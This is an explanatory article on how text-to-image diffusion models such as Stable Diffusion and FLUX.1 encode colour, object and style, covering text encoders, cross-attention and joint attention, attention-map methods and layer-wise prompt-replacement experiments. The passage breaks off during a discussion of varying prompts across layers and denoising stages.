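# How text-to-image diffusion models encode colour, object and style across their layers

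## How a prompt reaches the image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over a series of steps, with the prompt influencing each one. Much of the research on how these models work internally uses Stable Diffusion (2022) or FLUX.1 (Black Forest Labs, 2024), because anyone can download their weights.

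A prompt such as "red cat, oil painting" names three attributes, or visible properties, of the image: a colour, an object and a style. Layout, the arrangement of things within the frame, is another attribute. Researchers use the term localisation for the search for where in the network each attribute forms, including whether some layers determine the colour and others the object. Studies of the same model have given different answers, and much of the disagreement comes from how the prompt travels through the model.

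### Tokens and text encoders

Before image generation starts, a text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP splits text into tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed dictionary of 49,152 entries.

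Stable Diffusion receives 77 vectors for the prompt "red cat, oil painting", and only four of them stand for words. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes the layout as a start marker at position 0, the prompt's tokens, an end marker, and then padding up to position 76. This prompt has five tokens, since the comma counts as one. "Red" is at position 1, "cat" at 2, the comma at 3, "oil" at 4, "painting" at 5 and the end marker at 6, and padding fills positions 7 to 76.

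Inside the encoder, tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each output vector $y_i$ is a weighted average of the inputs, $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$. CLIP uses a causal mask, which sets $w_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j > i$, so each token is influenced only by itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "red" is therefore the same in "red cat" and "red house", but the vector for "cat" differs between "red cat" and "black cat". The vector for a word at the end of the prompt, such as "painting", can contain information from the whole prompt. CLIP's developers chose this mask to keep open the option of starting from an existing language model.

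Many newer image generators use T5, a language model from Google. Its encoder has what *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) calls a fully visible mask, which lets each token draw on the tokens before and after it. In "red cat", the encoding of "red" may therefore already contain information about "cat". The direction in which information passes between tokens is one reason why word order can change a picture.

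With either encoder, information about colour spreads from the colour word to the vectors for other words. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared "a pack of roses" with "a pack of blue roses" and discarded the vector for "blue". They could still use the vector for "roses" to carry the new colour, because the encoder had already mixed "blue" into it. Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder does not mask its padding, as Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, so the end marker and the padding can also carry parts of the prompt.

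### The noisy latent and the denoising step

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of an image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, and then ran the diffusion process on the latent. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, stored as 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, stored as 16,384.

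During training, the developers add random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real image and have the network predict that noise. The network sees the noisy latent $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$, and training minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

Generation starts with a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the latent, and a fixed rule removes part of the predicted noise. Each such pass is called a denoising step. Stable Diffusion commonly takes 50 steps, while the fastest version of FLUX.1 can generate an image in one. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use a variant called rectified flow, which has the same loop except that the network predicts the direction of a straight line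 from noise to image.

A network trained this way follows prompts only loosely, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supplied the usual remedy. The trainer replaces the condition with a blank in a fraction of cases (10 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network learns to predict noise with and without it. At generation time the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with the blank, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

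$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + \gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}}).$$

Ho and Salimans wrote the strength as $w$, with $\gamma = 1 + w$. In the convention of *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), a scale $\gamma$ of 0 gives the prediction without the prompt, 1 gives the prediction with it, and higher values go past that prediction, which improves the match to the prompt and reduces variety. The example code for Stable Diffusion 1 sets $\gamma$ to 7.5. If a value in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the sampler uses $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$.

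Guidance can also amplify the effect of an experiment. Suppose a researcher changes a layer and the prompted prediction shifts by a small amount. If the change affects only the prompted pass, the guided prediction shifts by 7.5 times that amount. If it shifts both passes equally, the guided prediction shifts by just the original amount. Two studies can therefore make the same change to the same layer and report effects of very different sizes.

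### How image positions take up words

Stable Diffusion 1's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent to a coarse grid and then expands it again. The words enter through its cross-attention layers. In each of these, every image position computes a query and every token supplies a key and a value:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(y),$$

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

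Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the layer's current representation of the image, the $W$ matrices are learned, and $d$ is the length of a query. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

This example uses one image position, on the cat's back, and only two tokens. The query is $(1, 1, 0, 2)$, so $d = 4$ and $\sqrt{d} = 2$.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
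|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 10) |

The output is $0.73 \times (10, 0) + 0.27 \times (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7)$, and the layer adds a transformed version of it to what the position already holds. A real layer does this for all 77 tokens and for thousands of positions. It does so several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. The weights for one token, laid out over the grid, are that token's attention map.

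A word's weight is not the same as its effect on the image. If the value for "red" is set to $(0, 0)$, the word's weight stays at 0.73, but it no longer adds anything to the image.

In this design, as Orgad and colleagues observed, the keys and values depend only on the text and do not depend on the image or the denoising step. This makes the matrices that produce them a convenient place to edit a model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these matrices hold 2.2 per cent of the U-Net's parameters. Every cross-attention layer receives the same 77 vectors at every step, but each layer has its own matrices, and the queries change as the picture forms.

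### The sixteen layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers. Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, list them in the order in which the latent passes through them. Numbered from the input, they are:

| Layers | Grid | Image positions | Part of the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | contracting |
| L3, L4 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | contracting |
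| L5, L6 | 16 × 16 | 256 | contracting |
| L7 | 8 × 8 | 64 | innermost |
| L8, L9, L10 | 16 × 16 | 256 | expanding |
| L11, L12, L13 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | expanding |
| L14, L15, L16 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | expanding |

Layers L5 to L10 are coarse, while L1 to L4 and L11 to L16 are fine. On the finest grid, one position covers 8 by 8 pixels, enough for a patch of fur. At L7, one position covers 64 by 64 pixels, and the whole cat may take up a dozen positions. These grid sizes give some reason to expect coarse layers to encode objects and fine layers to encode surface detail, but they don't prove it.

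Resolution and depth are easy to confuse because L1 and L16 work on the same grid but sit at opposite ends of the network, with L1 acting before any of the coarse layers. A finding that "the fine layers" control colour therefore doesn't show which end is responsible. There are also ten fine layers and only six coarse ones, so replacing all the fine layers is a larger intervention than replacing all the coarse ones.

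Self-attention layers and convolutions sit between the cross-attention layers. Self-attention passes information between image positions, and convolutions mix information from neighbouring positions. Both can spread colour information that enters at one cross-attention layer to parts of the image and network that did not get it directly from the word in the prompt.

### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

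Most leading models have since replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of blocks that all work at the same resolution. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among these models. Some earlier diffusion transformers kept cross-attention, but the current design puts words and image into a single sequence.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced this design with Stable Diffusion 3, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 builds on it. The model cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions and treats each patch as an image token. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 image tokens, the same number in every block. Text tokens and image tokens each compute queries, keys and values with their own matrices, and the block then joins the lists. In the notation of *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution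 Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), with $t$ for text and $v$ for visual,

$$K = [K_t; K_v], \qquad V = [V_t; V_v],$$

and every token, of either sort, attends over the whole joined list. The Stable Diffusion 3 developers trained this version against a cross-attention transformer on the same 12 million captioned images, and joint attention did better on validation loss, image quality and match to the prompt.

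*Seg4Diff* (2025) separates four interactions within this single attention operation, all under the same softmax: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. In the example of the position on the cat's back, adding one neighbouring image token with a scaled score of 3 lowers the weight on "red" from 0.73 to 0.24 and the weight on "cat" from 0.27 to 0.09, although the words' own scores have not changed. A low weight on a colour word in FLUX.1 is therefore not comparable with a low weight in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the softmax covers only the words.

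*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses that the text vectors also change from block to block in a joint-attention model, unlike in a U-Net. By the tenth block, the vector at the position of "red" has taken in information from the image nine times. In the U-Net, a researcher can give one layer a different prompt without changing the text at the other 15. Replacing a text vector at one block of a joint-attention model also affects all the blocks after it, unless the researcher restores the old vector.

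The newer models also combine several text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 runs the prompt through two CLIP encoders and T5. It merges the two CLIP outputs into 77 vectors and appends 77 from T5. A word such as "red" therefore appears twice in the sequence, encoded by CLIP using only the words before it and by T5 using the words on both sides. FLUX.1 has no official technical description, but *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs its design from the published code. FLUX.1 takes its per-token vectors, up to 512 of them, from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for a pooled vector, which summarises the whole prompt.

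That pooled vector gives the prompt a second route into the image. FLUX.1 combines it with the denoising step and uses the result to rescale, shift and gate the activations in its blocks, as *SHIFT* (2026) explains. Stable Diffusion 3 does much the same. A colour word could therefore affect the image even if no image position attends to it, and attention maps would not show this effect.

FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks, by Greenberg's count. In a double-stream block, text and image have separate weights and interact only through joint attention. *DifFRACT* (2026) diagrams this structure in detail. In a single-stream block, text and image share one set of weights. None of the 57 blocks is coarse or fine in the U-Net's sense, so a result such as "colour sits in L14 to L16" has no direct counterpart in the other architecture, and layers can be compared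 only by depth.

### Three meanings of "a layer encodes colour"

Research papers use the phrase for at least three different findings.

- **Colour can be read from the layer.** A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, predicts the colour of the picture from the layer's activations (the numbers it computes).
- **The layer receives the colour word.** Its image positions give the token "red" a large attention weight.
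- **Changing the layer changes the colour.** A researcher alters the layer's activations, or the prompt it gets, and the cat comes out green.

In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between passive diagnostic tools, such as probes, and interventions that disturb the model. The distinction is needed because the three findings can occur in any combination.

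A probe may succeed at a layer that only passes on a colour determined elsewhere. It may also rely on a correlate of the colour. For example, a probe can predict red well from a layer that represents roses, whether or not that layer represents redness. Attention can mislead too, since the example with a value of zero shows that a layer can attend to "red" without affecting the image. Lin and colleagues also warn against equating attention with explanation, though they grant that it helps to form hypotheses. Self-attention layers in a U-Net receive no words, but altering one could well change the colour.

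Intervention gives the most direct evidence of the three, but it can still mislead. If several layers each supply the colour, disabling any one of them may change nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that none matters. A crude intervention can also spoil the colour along with everything else, which is little evidence that the affected layer handles colour in particular.

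### Judging the result with CLIP score

An intervention study needs a way to check whether, for example, a red cat is still red after the intervention. With thousands of images to check, most researchers use CLIP. Its image encoder turns the picture into one vector, its text encoder turns a phrase such as "red" or "oil painting" into another, and the cosine similarity of the two is the CLIP score. CLIP learned to place matching images and text close together by training on 400 million captioned images, picking out the true pairs in batches of 32,768.

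Stable Diffusion can follow a prompt well for a single attribute. Orgad and colleagues generated 24 images for each of 104 prompts and used CLIP to test which of two descriptions matched each image better, one that named an attribute or one that left it open. The specific description matched better for 98 per cent of the images when the prompt had named the attribute, and for 10.5 per cent when it had not. The conditions were favourable because the team had first removed the prompts that Stable Diffusion handled badly.

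CLIP is much worse at telling which attribute belongs to which object. In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) note that a model prompted with "a golden car and a red watch" may draw a golden watch and a red car. The picture still contains everything the prompt mentions, so its CLIP score can stay high. They built a test from 100 such pairs of objects, each with a correct sentence and one in which the attributes are swapped. A model trained specifically to check attributes was clearly better than CLIP at picking the correct sentence. CLIP is also poor at counting.

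"Red cat, oil painting" has only one object, which avoids the worst of this problem. Even so, CLIP may give a grey cat in front of a red curtain a high score for "red", so an experiment that moved the colour from the fur to the background could appear to have had no effect. Stable Diffusion 1 also uses CLIP as its text encoder, so the image generator and the scoring model may share the same weaknesses. CompVis lists "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" among the prompts that Stable Diffusion 1 handles poorly, and CLIP is poorly suited to scoring images of this kind.

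### Prompt-dependent and prompt-free methods

Methods for finding an attribute also differ in whether they depend on the words that name it in the prompt. Prompt-dependent methods include measuring attention to "red" and prompt replacement, which gives some layers "green cat" while the rest keep "red cat". Causal tracing is also prompt-dependent. The researcher corrupts the vectors for the colour word, then restores one layer's original activations to see whether the colour returns.

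A prompt-free method searches the model's activations for an attribute that the prompt does not name. The model may still get a prompt, but an underspecified one, meaning that it leaves the attribute open, such as "a photo of flowers" when the attribute is colour. The image will still have some colour. Given "a pack of roses", Stable Diffusion tends to draw red ones, although the prompt contains no "red" token whose attention could be mapped.

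Prompt-dependent methods find where a colour word affects the image, which may not be where the network represents colour. Prompt-free methods can study colours that no word requested, but someone has to label the images first, often with CLIP again. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe found.

Some methods mix the two. In one form of steering, a researcher computes the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the word "red", then adds that difference while the model draws from a prompt that mentions no colour. Orgad and colleagues' editing technique also mixes the two. It adjusts the key and value matrices so that the vectors of "a pack of roses" give nearly the same keys and values as the corresponding vectors of "a pack of blue roses". The model then draws blue roses even when the prompt does not mention blue. Across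 their test prompts, such edits raised the share of images with the new attribute from 10.5 to 88 per cent. Because the technique changes all 16 cross-attention layers at once, its success does not show which layers are needed for the colour.

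## Attention maps: which words each layer and head reads

Researchers can record a word's attention maps without interfering with the model as it generates an image. This makes the maps the easiest evidence to collect about where a colour or style word affects the image.

### Combining thousands of maps into one

Each head in each cross-attention layer produces one map for "red" in the prompt "red cat, oil painting" at each denoising step. The map's size depends on the layer's grid. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, or 128 heads in total, so 50 steps produce 6,400 maps for "red".

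Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, reduced such a pile to one heat map per word. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every map to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and adds them all up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,\,i,\,h} \tilde F^{(i,h)}_{t,k}[x,y],$$

where $k$ is the word, $t$ the step, $i$ the layer, $h$ the head and $\tilde F$ the enlarged map. To get a region with a sharp edge, they keep the pixels that reach at least a fraction $\tau$ of the map's maximum. With $\tau = 0.4$ and a maximum of 50, a pixel needs a value of 20. The sum runs over all layers, so a DAAM map cannot show whether coarse and fine layers attend to different words, a comparison that Voynov and colleagues made with a ratio of attention to object words and to appearance words.

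To test how accurately the maps for nouns locate objects, the team generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary photo captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped at random. Two annotators outlined the objects by hand. The team scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. At $\tau = 0.4$, DAAM averaged 60.7 per cent on the ordinary captions and 58.3 per cent on the scrambled ones. A mask over the whole image scored about 20 per cent, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects, scored about 71 per cent.

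Words such as "running" have no clear outline to compare a map with, so Tang and colleagues used human ratings for other parts of speech. They sampled 2,800 words from their prompts, and three raters judged each map on a five-point scale from bad to excellent. Six parts of speech had enough words concrete enough to judge, and their mean scores were between 3.4 and 4.2. Adjectives, verbs and nouns scored close to "good", while numerals and adverbs scored closer to "fair". These ratings show that the maps look plausible, but the team concedes that more than one map could look plausible for the same word, and that the map for "quickly" might suit "running" equally well.

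### Adjectives that spread beyond their nouns

Tang and colleagues compared the maps of grammatically linked words across 1,000 captions and found that an adjective's map, such as that for "red", tends to contain the map of its noun, such as "cat", though one would expect the opposite. On average, 77.6 per cent of the noun's region lay within the adjective's, but only 62.4 per cent of the adjective's region lay within the noun's. Adjective and noun had an IoU of 51.1 per cent, only slightly above the 47.5 per cent for pairs of unrelated words.

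They then tested whether the spread affects the picture, using a technique from *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022). The model generates a picture from a new prompt, but each cross-attention layer uses the maps $M$ from the old prompt with the values $V$ from the new one, so its output is $M_{\text{old}}V_{\text{new}}$. Hertz and colleagues started with a picture of a lemon cake and produced pictures of other kinds of cake with the same layout.

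Tang and colleagues replaced only the word "rusty" in the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it turned to wood. When they varied the colour of a car driving down a street, the street took on some of the colour too. They attribute this to the adjective's overly broad attention. But "shed" comes after "wooden" in the prompt, so the text encoder may have mixed wood into the vector for "shed", and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. It does establish that a colour can change while every cross-attention map stays the same. The new colour must have come through the values, since only they had changed.

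Overlapping maps also accompany failures to draw two objects. In prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion drew both objects at least 71.7 per cent of the time when their maps overlapped little, and at most 36 per cent of the time when they overlapped heavily. It is unclear whether the overlap causes the failures or results from them, since an image with only a zebra has just one animal for both words' maps to highlight.

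### Object words and style words in paintings

Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, applied DAAM to style. They combined 80 objects, 50 artists and art movements and four phrasings into 16,000 prompts, such as "a painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style", and gave them to Stable Diffusion XL, a larger U-Net model. For each image they measured the overlap between the object word's map and the style word's map. Their baseline was the average overlap when they paired either of those words with another word in the prompt. The difference,

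$$\Delta = \text{baseline IoU} - \text{IoU of object and style},$$

is positive when object and style occupy more separate regions than words in that prompt usually do.

On average, the object–style overlap was 0.64 standard deviations below the baseline. In the giraffe picture, the object word's attention map covers the animal and the style word's map covers nearly everything else. Ferrara and colleagues call this kind of separation the predominant behaviour and write that "in many cases" style words mark background and texture. They give no percentage, and their measure could not provide one because it records only whether two regions overlap, not what they contain.

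The separation depends heavily on the words:

| Kind of word | Clearest separation (mean Δ) | Weakest separation (mean Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | giraffe 0.43, banana 0.39 | person 0.03, bed 0.04 |
| Artist | Dürer 0.35, Sargent 0.33 | Rembrandt −0.07, Kirchner 0.09 |
| Movement | New Realism 0.39, Rococo 0.38 | Baroque 0.07, Expressionism 0.09 |

Rembrandt is the only artist with a negative average. For "a cow with Rembrandt style", the model put clothes on the cow, and the style word's map covers part of the clothing. For a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the model added a woman beside the carrot. An artist's name can evidently bring in that artist's usual subjects, in which case the "style" word is partly an object word. Ferrara and colleagues also suggest that figurative movements separate better than abstract ones, but Baroque painting is figurative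 and has the lowest score of any movement.

If a style word's attention map is concentrated on the background, that is weak evidence that the style affects only the background. If the giraffe is also painted in cubist facets, the style has reached positions where the style word had little weight. It could have spread there through self-attention, or through the end marker and padding tokens.

### One number per head

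DAAM treats all heads alike. Researchers can tell them apart by matching each U-Net head's queries against the key of any word, including words that aren't in the prompt. *BiasMap* (2025) uses a technique called OVAM to draw maps for such words. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of matching to score each of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 heads for 34 concepts, including colour, material, image style and animals.

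Each concept has ten example words, such as "red" and "blue" for colour. The model generates 2,100 images from varied prompts, and at every step and every head the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw one example word per concept at random and compute its key with that head's own key matrix.
2. Match the head's image queries against all these keys and apply the softmax, so that the concepts compete at each position.
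3. Average each concept's weight over all positions.
4. Give one point to the concept with the highest average.

If "red" averages 0.06 at one head, "dog" 0.04, "wood" 0.03 and everything else less, colour gets one point at that head. The whole run produces 105,000 points per head (2,100 images times 50 steps). A concept's points at the 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128, form its head relevance vector, so an entry of 1 is average. Typical score sizes differ by a factor of eight between heads, so counting points instead of adding up the weights keeps heads with large scores from dominating.

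The vector only records matches between words and image positions, so Park and colleagues tested it with an intervention they call ordered weakening. They multiplied a head's attention weights for all the words of the prompt by −2 at every step, leaving the start and end markers unchanged. They did this to more and more heads, once starting with the most relevant to a concept and once with the least relevant. If the vector ranks the heads correctly, the concept should disappear sooner when the most relevant heads are weakened first.

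When the researchers weakened the heads most relevant to material first, a copper object no longer looked like copper after 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper stayed visible until they had weakened 71. To measure this difference, they plotted the CLIP score for the concept against the number of weakened heads and took the area between the two curves. An area of zero would mean that the order makes no difference. They also tried three random orders.

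| Concept | Area, ordered by relevance | Random orders, mean | Random orders, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 7.33 | 0.04 | −3.39 to 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 | −1.94 to 5.85 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 | −1.89 to 2.20 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 | −2.91 to 3.02 |

The evidence is good for style and animals but weaker for colour and material, where one of three random orders came fairly close to the relevance order. However, the colour test used words that were not used to build the vector, such as "coral" and "teal", while some of the style words were used both to build the vector and to test it.

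Multiplying by −2 also has a stronger effect than switching a head off. In the earlier example of a position on the cat's back, the two words together contributed (7.3, 2.7) to the output. After weakening, they contribute (−14.6, −5.4), which pushes the image away from both "red" and "cat". Park and colleagues report that weakening works well with factors below zero. The test therefore shows that some heads can affect colour more than others, but not whether the model needs those heads to make a cat red.

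A second experiment deals more directly with colour. Stable Diffusion tends to draw the plant when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. To correct this, Park and colleagues rescaled the word's attention at each head by twice the head's entry for colour minus its entry for plants. Across ten such ambiguous cases, including "Apple" as a brand, the share of images that human judges said showed the wrong meaning fell from 63.0 to 15.9 per cent. Whether the model draws a word as a colour or an object can therefore depend on which heads attend to it most.

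A follow-up, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), built DAAM maps from 30 heads at a time and tested them on 100 images of animals. Maps from the 30 heads most relevant to animals reached an IoU of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for all 128 heads and 0.62 for the 30 least relevant. Even heads that seldom favour animal words can locate an animal fairly well, so a good outline is weak evidence that the heads that produced it determine what the animal looks like.

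### Maps for diffusion transformers

In FLUX.1 the text vectors change from block to block, so researchers cannot simply match a word that isn't in the prompt against one block's queries, and adding the word to the prompt would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) instead encodes single words such as "cat" and "sky" with T5 and sends these concept vectors through the blocks alongside the prompt, using the same matrices as for text. The concept vectors attend to the image tokens and to one another, but the image and prompt tokens do not attend to them, so the picture does not change.

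Helbling and colleagues compute the map from the attention outputs instead of the usual attention weights, which come earlier in the computation. They take the dot product between the output $o_x$ of an image patch and the output $o_c$ of each concept, then apply a softmax over the concepts. If a patch scores 3 with "cat" and 1 with "sky", the softmax gives 0.88 for "cat" and 0.12 for "sky".

They tested the maps on real photographs by adding noise to each one, passing it through FLUX.1's fast version and comparing the maps with existing outlines. On 4,276 images with one main object each, the method reached an IoU of 71.0 per cent, compared with 59.9 for FLUX.1's ordinary attention maps, 64.6 for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL and 29.7 for the same comparison made between value vectors. On photographs with several kinds of object, the method scored 51.4 per cent and ordinary attention maps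 scored 27.0. Later blocks gave better outlines than earlier ones, and combining all blocks worked better than using any single one.

This is evidence that objects can be read from FLUX.1's activations, but it has the same limits as evidence from a linear probe. The quantitative tests also covered only objects, and colour and style have no outline to compare a map with.

Ordinary attention maps are still useful in these models. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses maps from the first few steps to predict whether an image will turn out well. When FLUX failed to draw the building blocks named in the prompt, the map for those words was scattered over the picture.

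In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) made each token in a single head of Stable Diffusion 3 attend only to itself, then steered the image away from the result. Some heads changed the lighting, one slanted the whole picture, and others strengthened a blue tone. They picked out these examples by eye. The intervention cuts image tokens off from each other as well as from the words, so a head that shifts the colour tone does not necessarily attend to colour words.

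### From attention to encoding

DAAM-style maps are still used, although *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats the caution that they are not true object masks. A harder problem is that attention weight does not always match influence on the image.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, averaged the attention weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the start marker takes more than 0.9 of the total. Its vector is the same for every prompt because of CLIP's causal mask. The words, the end marker and the padding share the rest. A heat map scaled to its own maximum hides this, so the map for "red" can highlight the whole cat even when the word's weight is only a few hundredths.

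An attention map can reveal more than where a word applies in the image. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to name one of ten colours from the attention map of the colour word in prompts such as "a red car". Averaged over layers, the classifiers were right 76 per cent of the time for red and 93 per cent for orange. With the map for "car", they were right 38 and 80 per cent of the time. The maps may contain information about the colour in the image, or each colour word's key may leave a recognisable pattern that lets the classifier identify the word without any information about the car's colour.

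Editing experiments suggest that attention maps do affect the image in some way. When Liu and colleagues kept a black car's map for the colour word in all layers and asked for a coral car, the car did not turn coral. Hertz and colleagues found a similar effect on shape: a car drawn with a bicycle's maps at every step came out as a bicycle. In Tang and colleagues' street scenes, however, the new colour appeared even with fixed maps, so neither the map nor the value determines the colour alone.

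Attention maps from late steps give a further reason for doubt, because they can outline an object neatly when its word has almost stopped affecting the picture. By then a cat, for example, is already there, so its positions match the word "cat" well. Tang and colleagues found that using maps from all steps, including late ones, improves DAAM's outlines. Yet *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) describes cross-attention as "almost irrelevant" after the initial phase. Yi and colleagues generated 30,000 images and dropped the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps. On a CLIP similarity scale where 1 means no change, the images scored 0.996 against the originals in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.998 in version 2.1. The cut-off varies by model. In PixArt-Alpha, an early diffusion transformer, dropping the prompt for the last 30 steps lowered the similarity to 0.744, compared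 with 0.971 in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

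## Giving different layers different prompts

Voynov and colleagues gave the prompt "green lizard" to a few coarse cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and "red cube" to all the others, and the model drew a red lizard. When they swapped the prompts, it drew a green cube. In both images, the object came from the prompt given to the coarse layers and the colour from the prompt given to the others.

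The result is more impressive for the object than for the colour, because the object prompt determined the object despite going to only three of the 16 layers, L6 to L8. The colour prompt went to the other 13, including three coarse ones (L5, L9 and L10), so it may have determined the colour partly because it went to more layers. However, each layer received a complete prompt, so L6 to L8 also received the word "green", which had no visible effect on the lizard.

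### Measuring the split

Voynov and colleagues followed this demonstration with two measurements. For the first, they combined 50 object words with 20 appearance words in both orders, as in "fuzzy dog" and "dog, fuzzy", and generated eight images for each of the 2,000 prompts. At every layer, they divided the average attention on the object word by the average attention on the appearance word. This ratio was higher in coarse layers than in fine ones.

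Using both orders was a sensible precaution because CLIP's causal mask lets the earlier word affect the vector of the later one. But the appearance words describe texture ("fuzzy", "striped") or style ("rustic", "futuristic"), and none names a colour, so the ratio is not direct evidence about colour words.

The other measurement, a prompt replacement test, did include colour. From lists of 13 objects, 11 colours and seven styles, the team made prompts such as "red house, graffiti" and drew 64 random pairs. One prompt in each pair went to a subset of the layers and the other to the rest. The subset grew outwards from the middle of the U-Net: no layers, L7, L6–L7, L6–L8, L5–L8, L5–L9, L5–L10 and finally all 16. The team generated eight images for each pair and subset, 4,096 in total, and used CLIP scores to measure how closely the object, colour and style in each image matched each prompt.

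The object changed to match the new prompt when only the coarse layers had received it, while the colour changed only once every layer had. Style fell in between because, according to Voynov and colleagues, a style word can describe both shapes and surfaces. In one series that moved from "Blue car, impressionism" to "Red house, graffiti", the house appeared well before it turned red.

Six layers determined the object even though the other ten received a different prompt, so the object isn't simply set by the prompt that most layers receive. The colour result is harder to interpret because ten layers change prompt at once between the last two subsets, five on the 32 × 32 grid and five on the 64 × 64 grid. The test shows that changing the prompt in the coarse layers alone is not enough to change the colour, but it cannot show which of the fine layers are needed.

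### Layers and denoising stages together

In *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023), Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues varied the prompt over the course of denoising as well as across layers. Their method, MATTE, was meant to extract colour, object, style and layout separately from a reference picture, so they first looked for where each attribute enters Stable Diffusion. They divided the layers into three groups and denoising into four stages, then gave each combination its own prompt. Their main example produced a red standing cat in an oil painting style. Italics mark the words that match the picture.

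| Layers | 0–20% of denoising | 20–40% | 40–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L14–L16 | blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti | blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti |
| L3–L5, L10–L13 | *red*, lizard, sitting, *oil painting* | *red*, lizard, sitting, *oil painting* | white, lizard, sitting, graffiti | white, lizard, sitting, graffiti |
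| L6–L9 | green, cow, *standing* | green, *cat*, sitting | green, *cat*, sitting | green, cow, sitting |

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from this grid that colour and style depend on L3–L5 and L10–L13 during the first two stages. They concluded that the object depends on L6–L9 during the two middle stages, and that layout depends on the same layers during the first stage only. In their view, neither the 64 × 64 layers (L1, L2 and L14–L16) nor the last fifth of denoising affects any of the four attributes.

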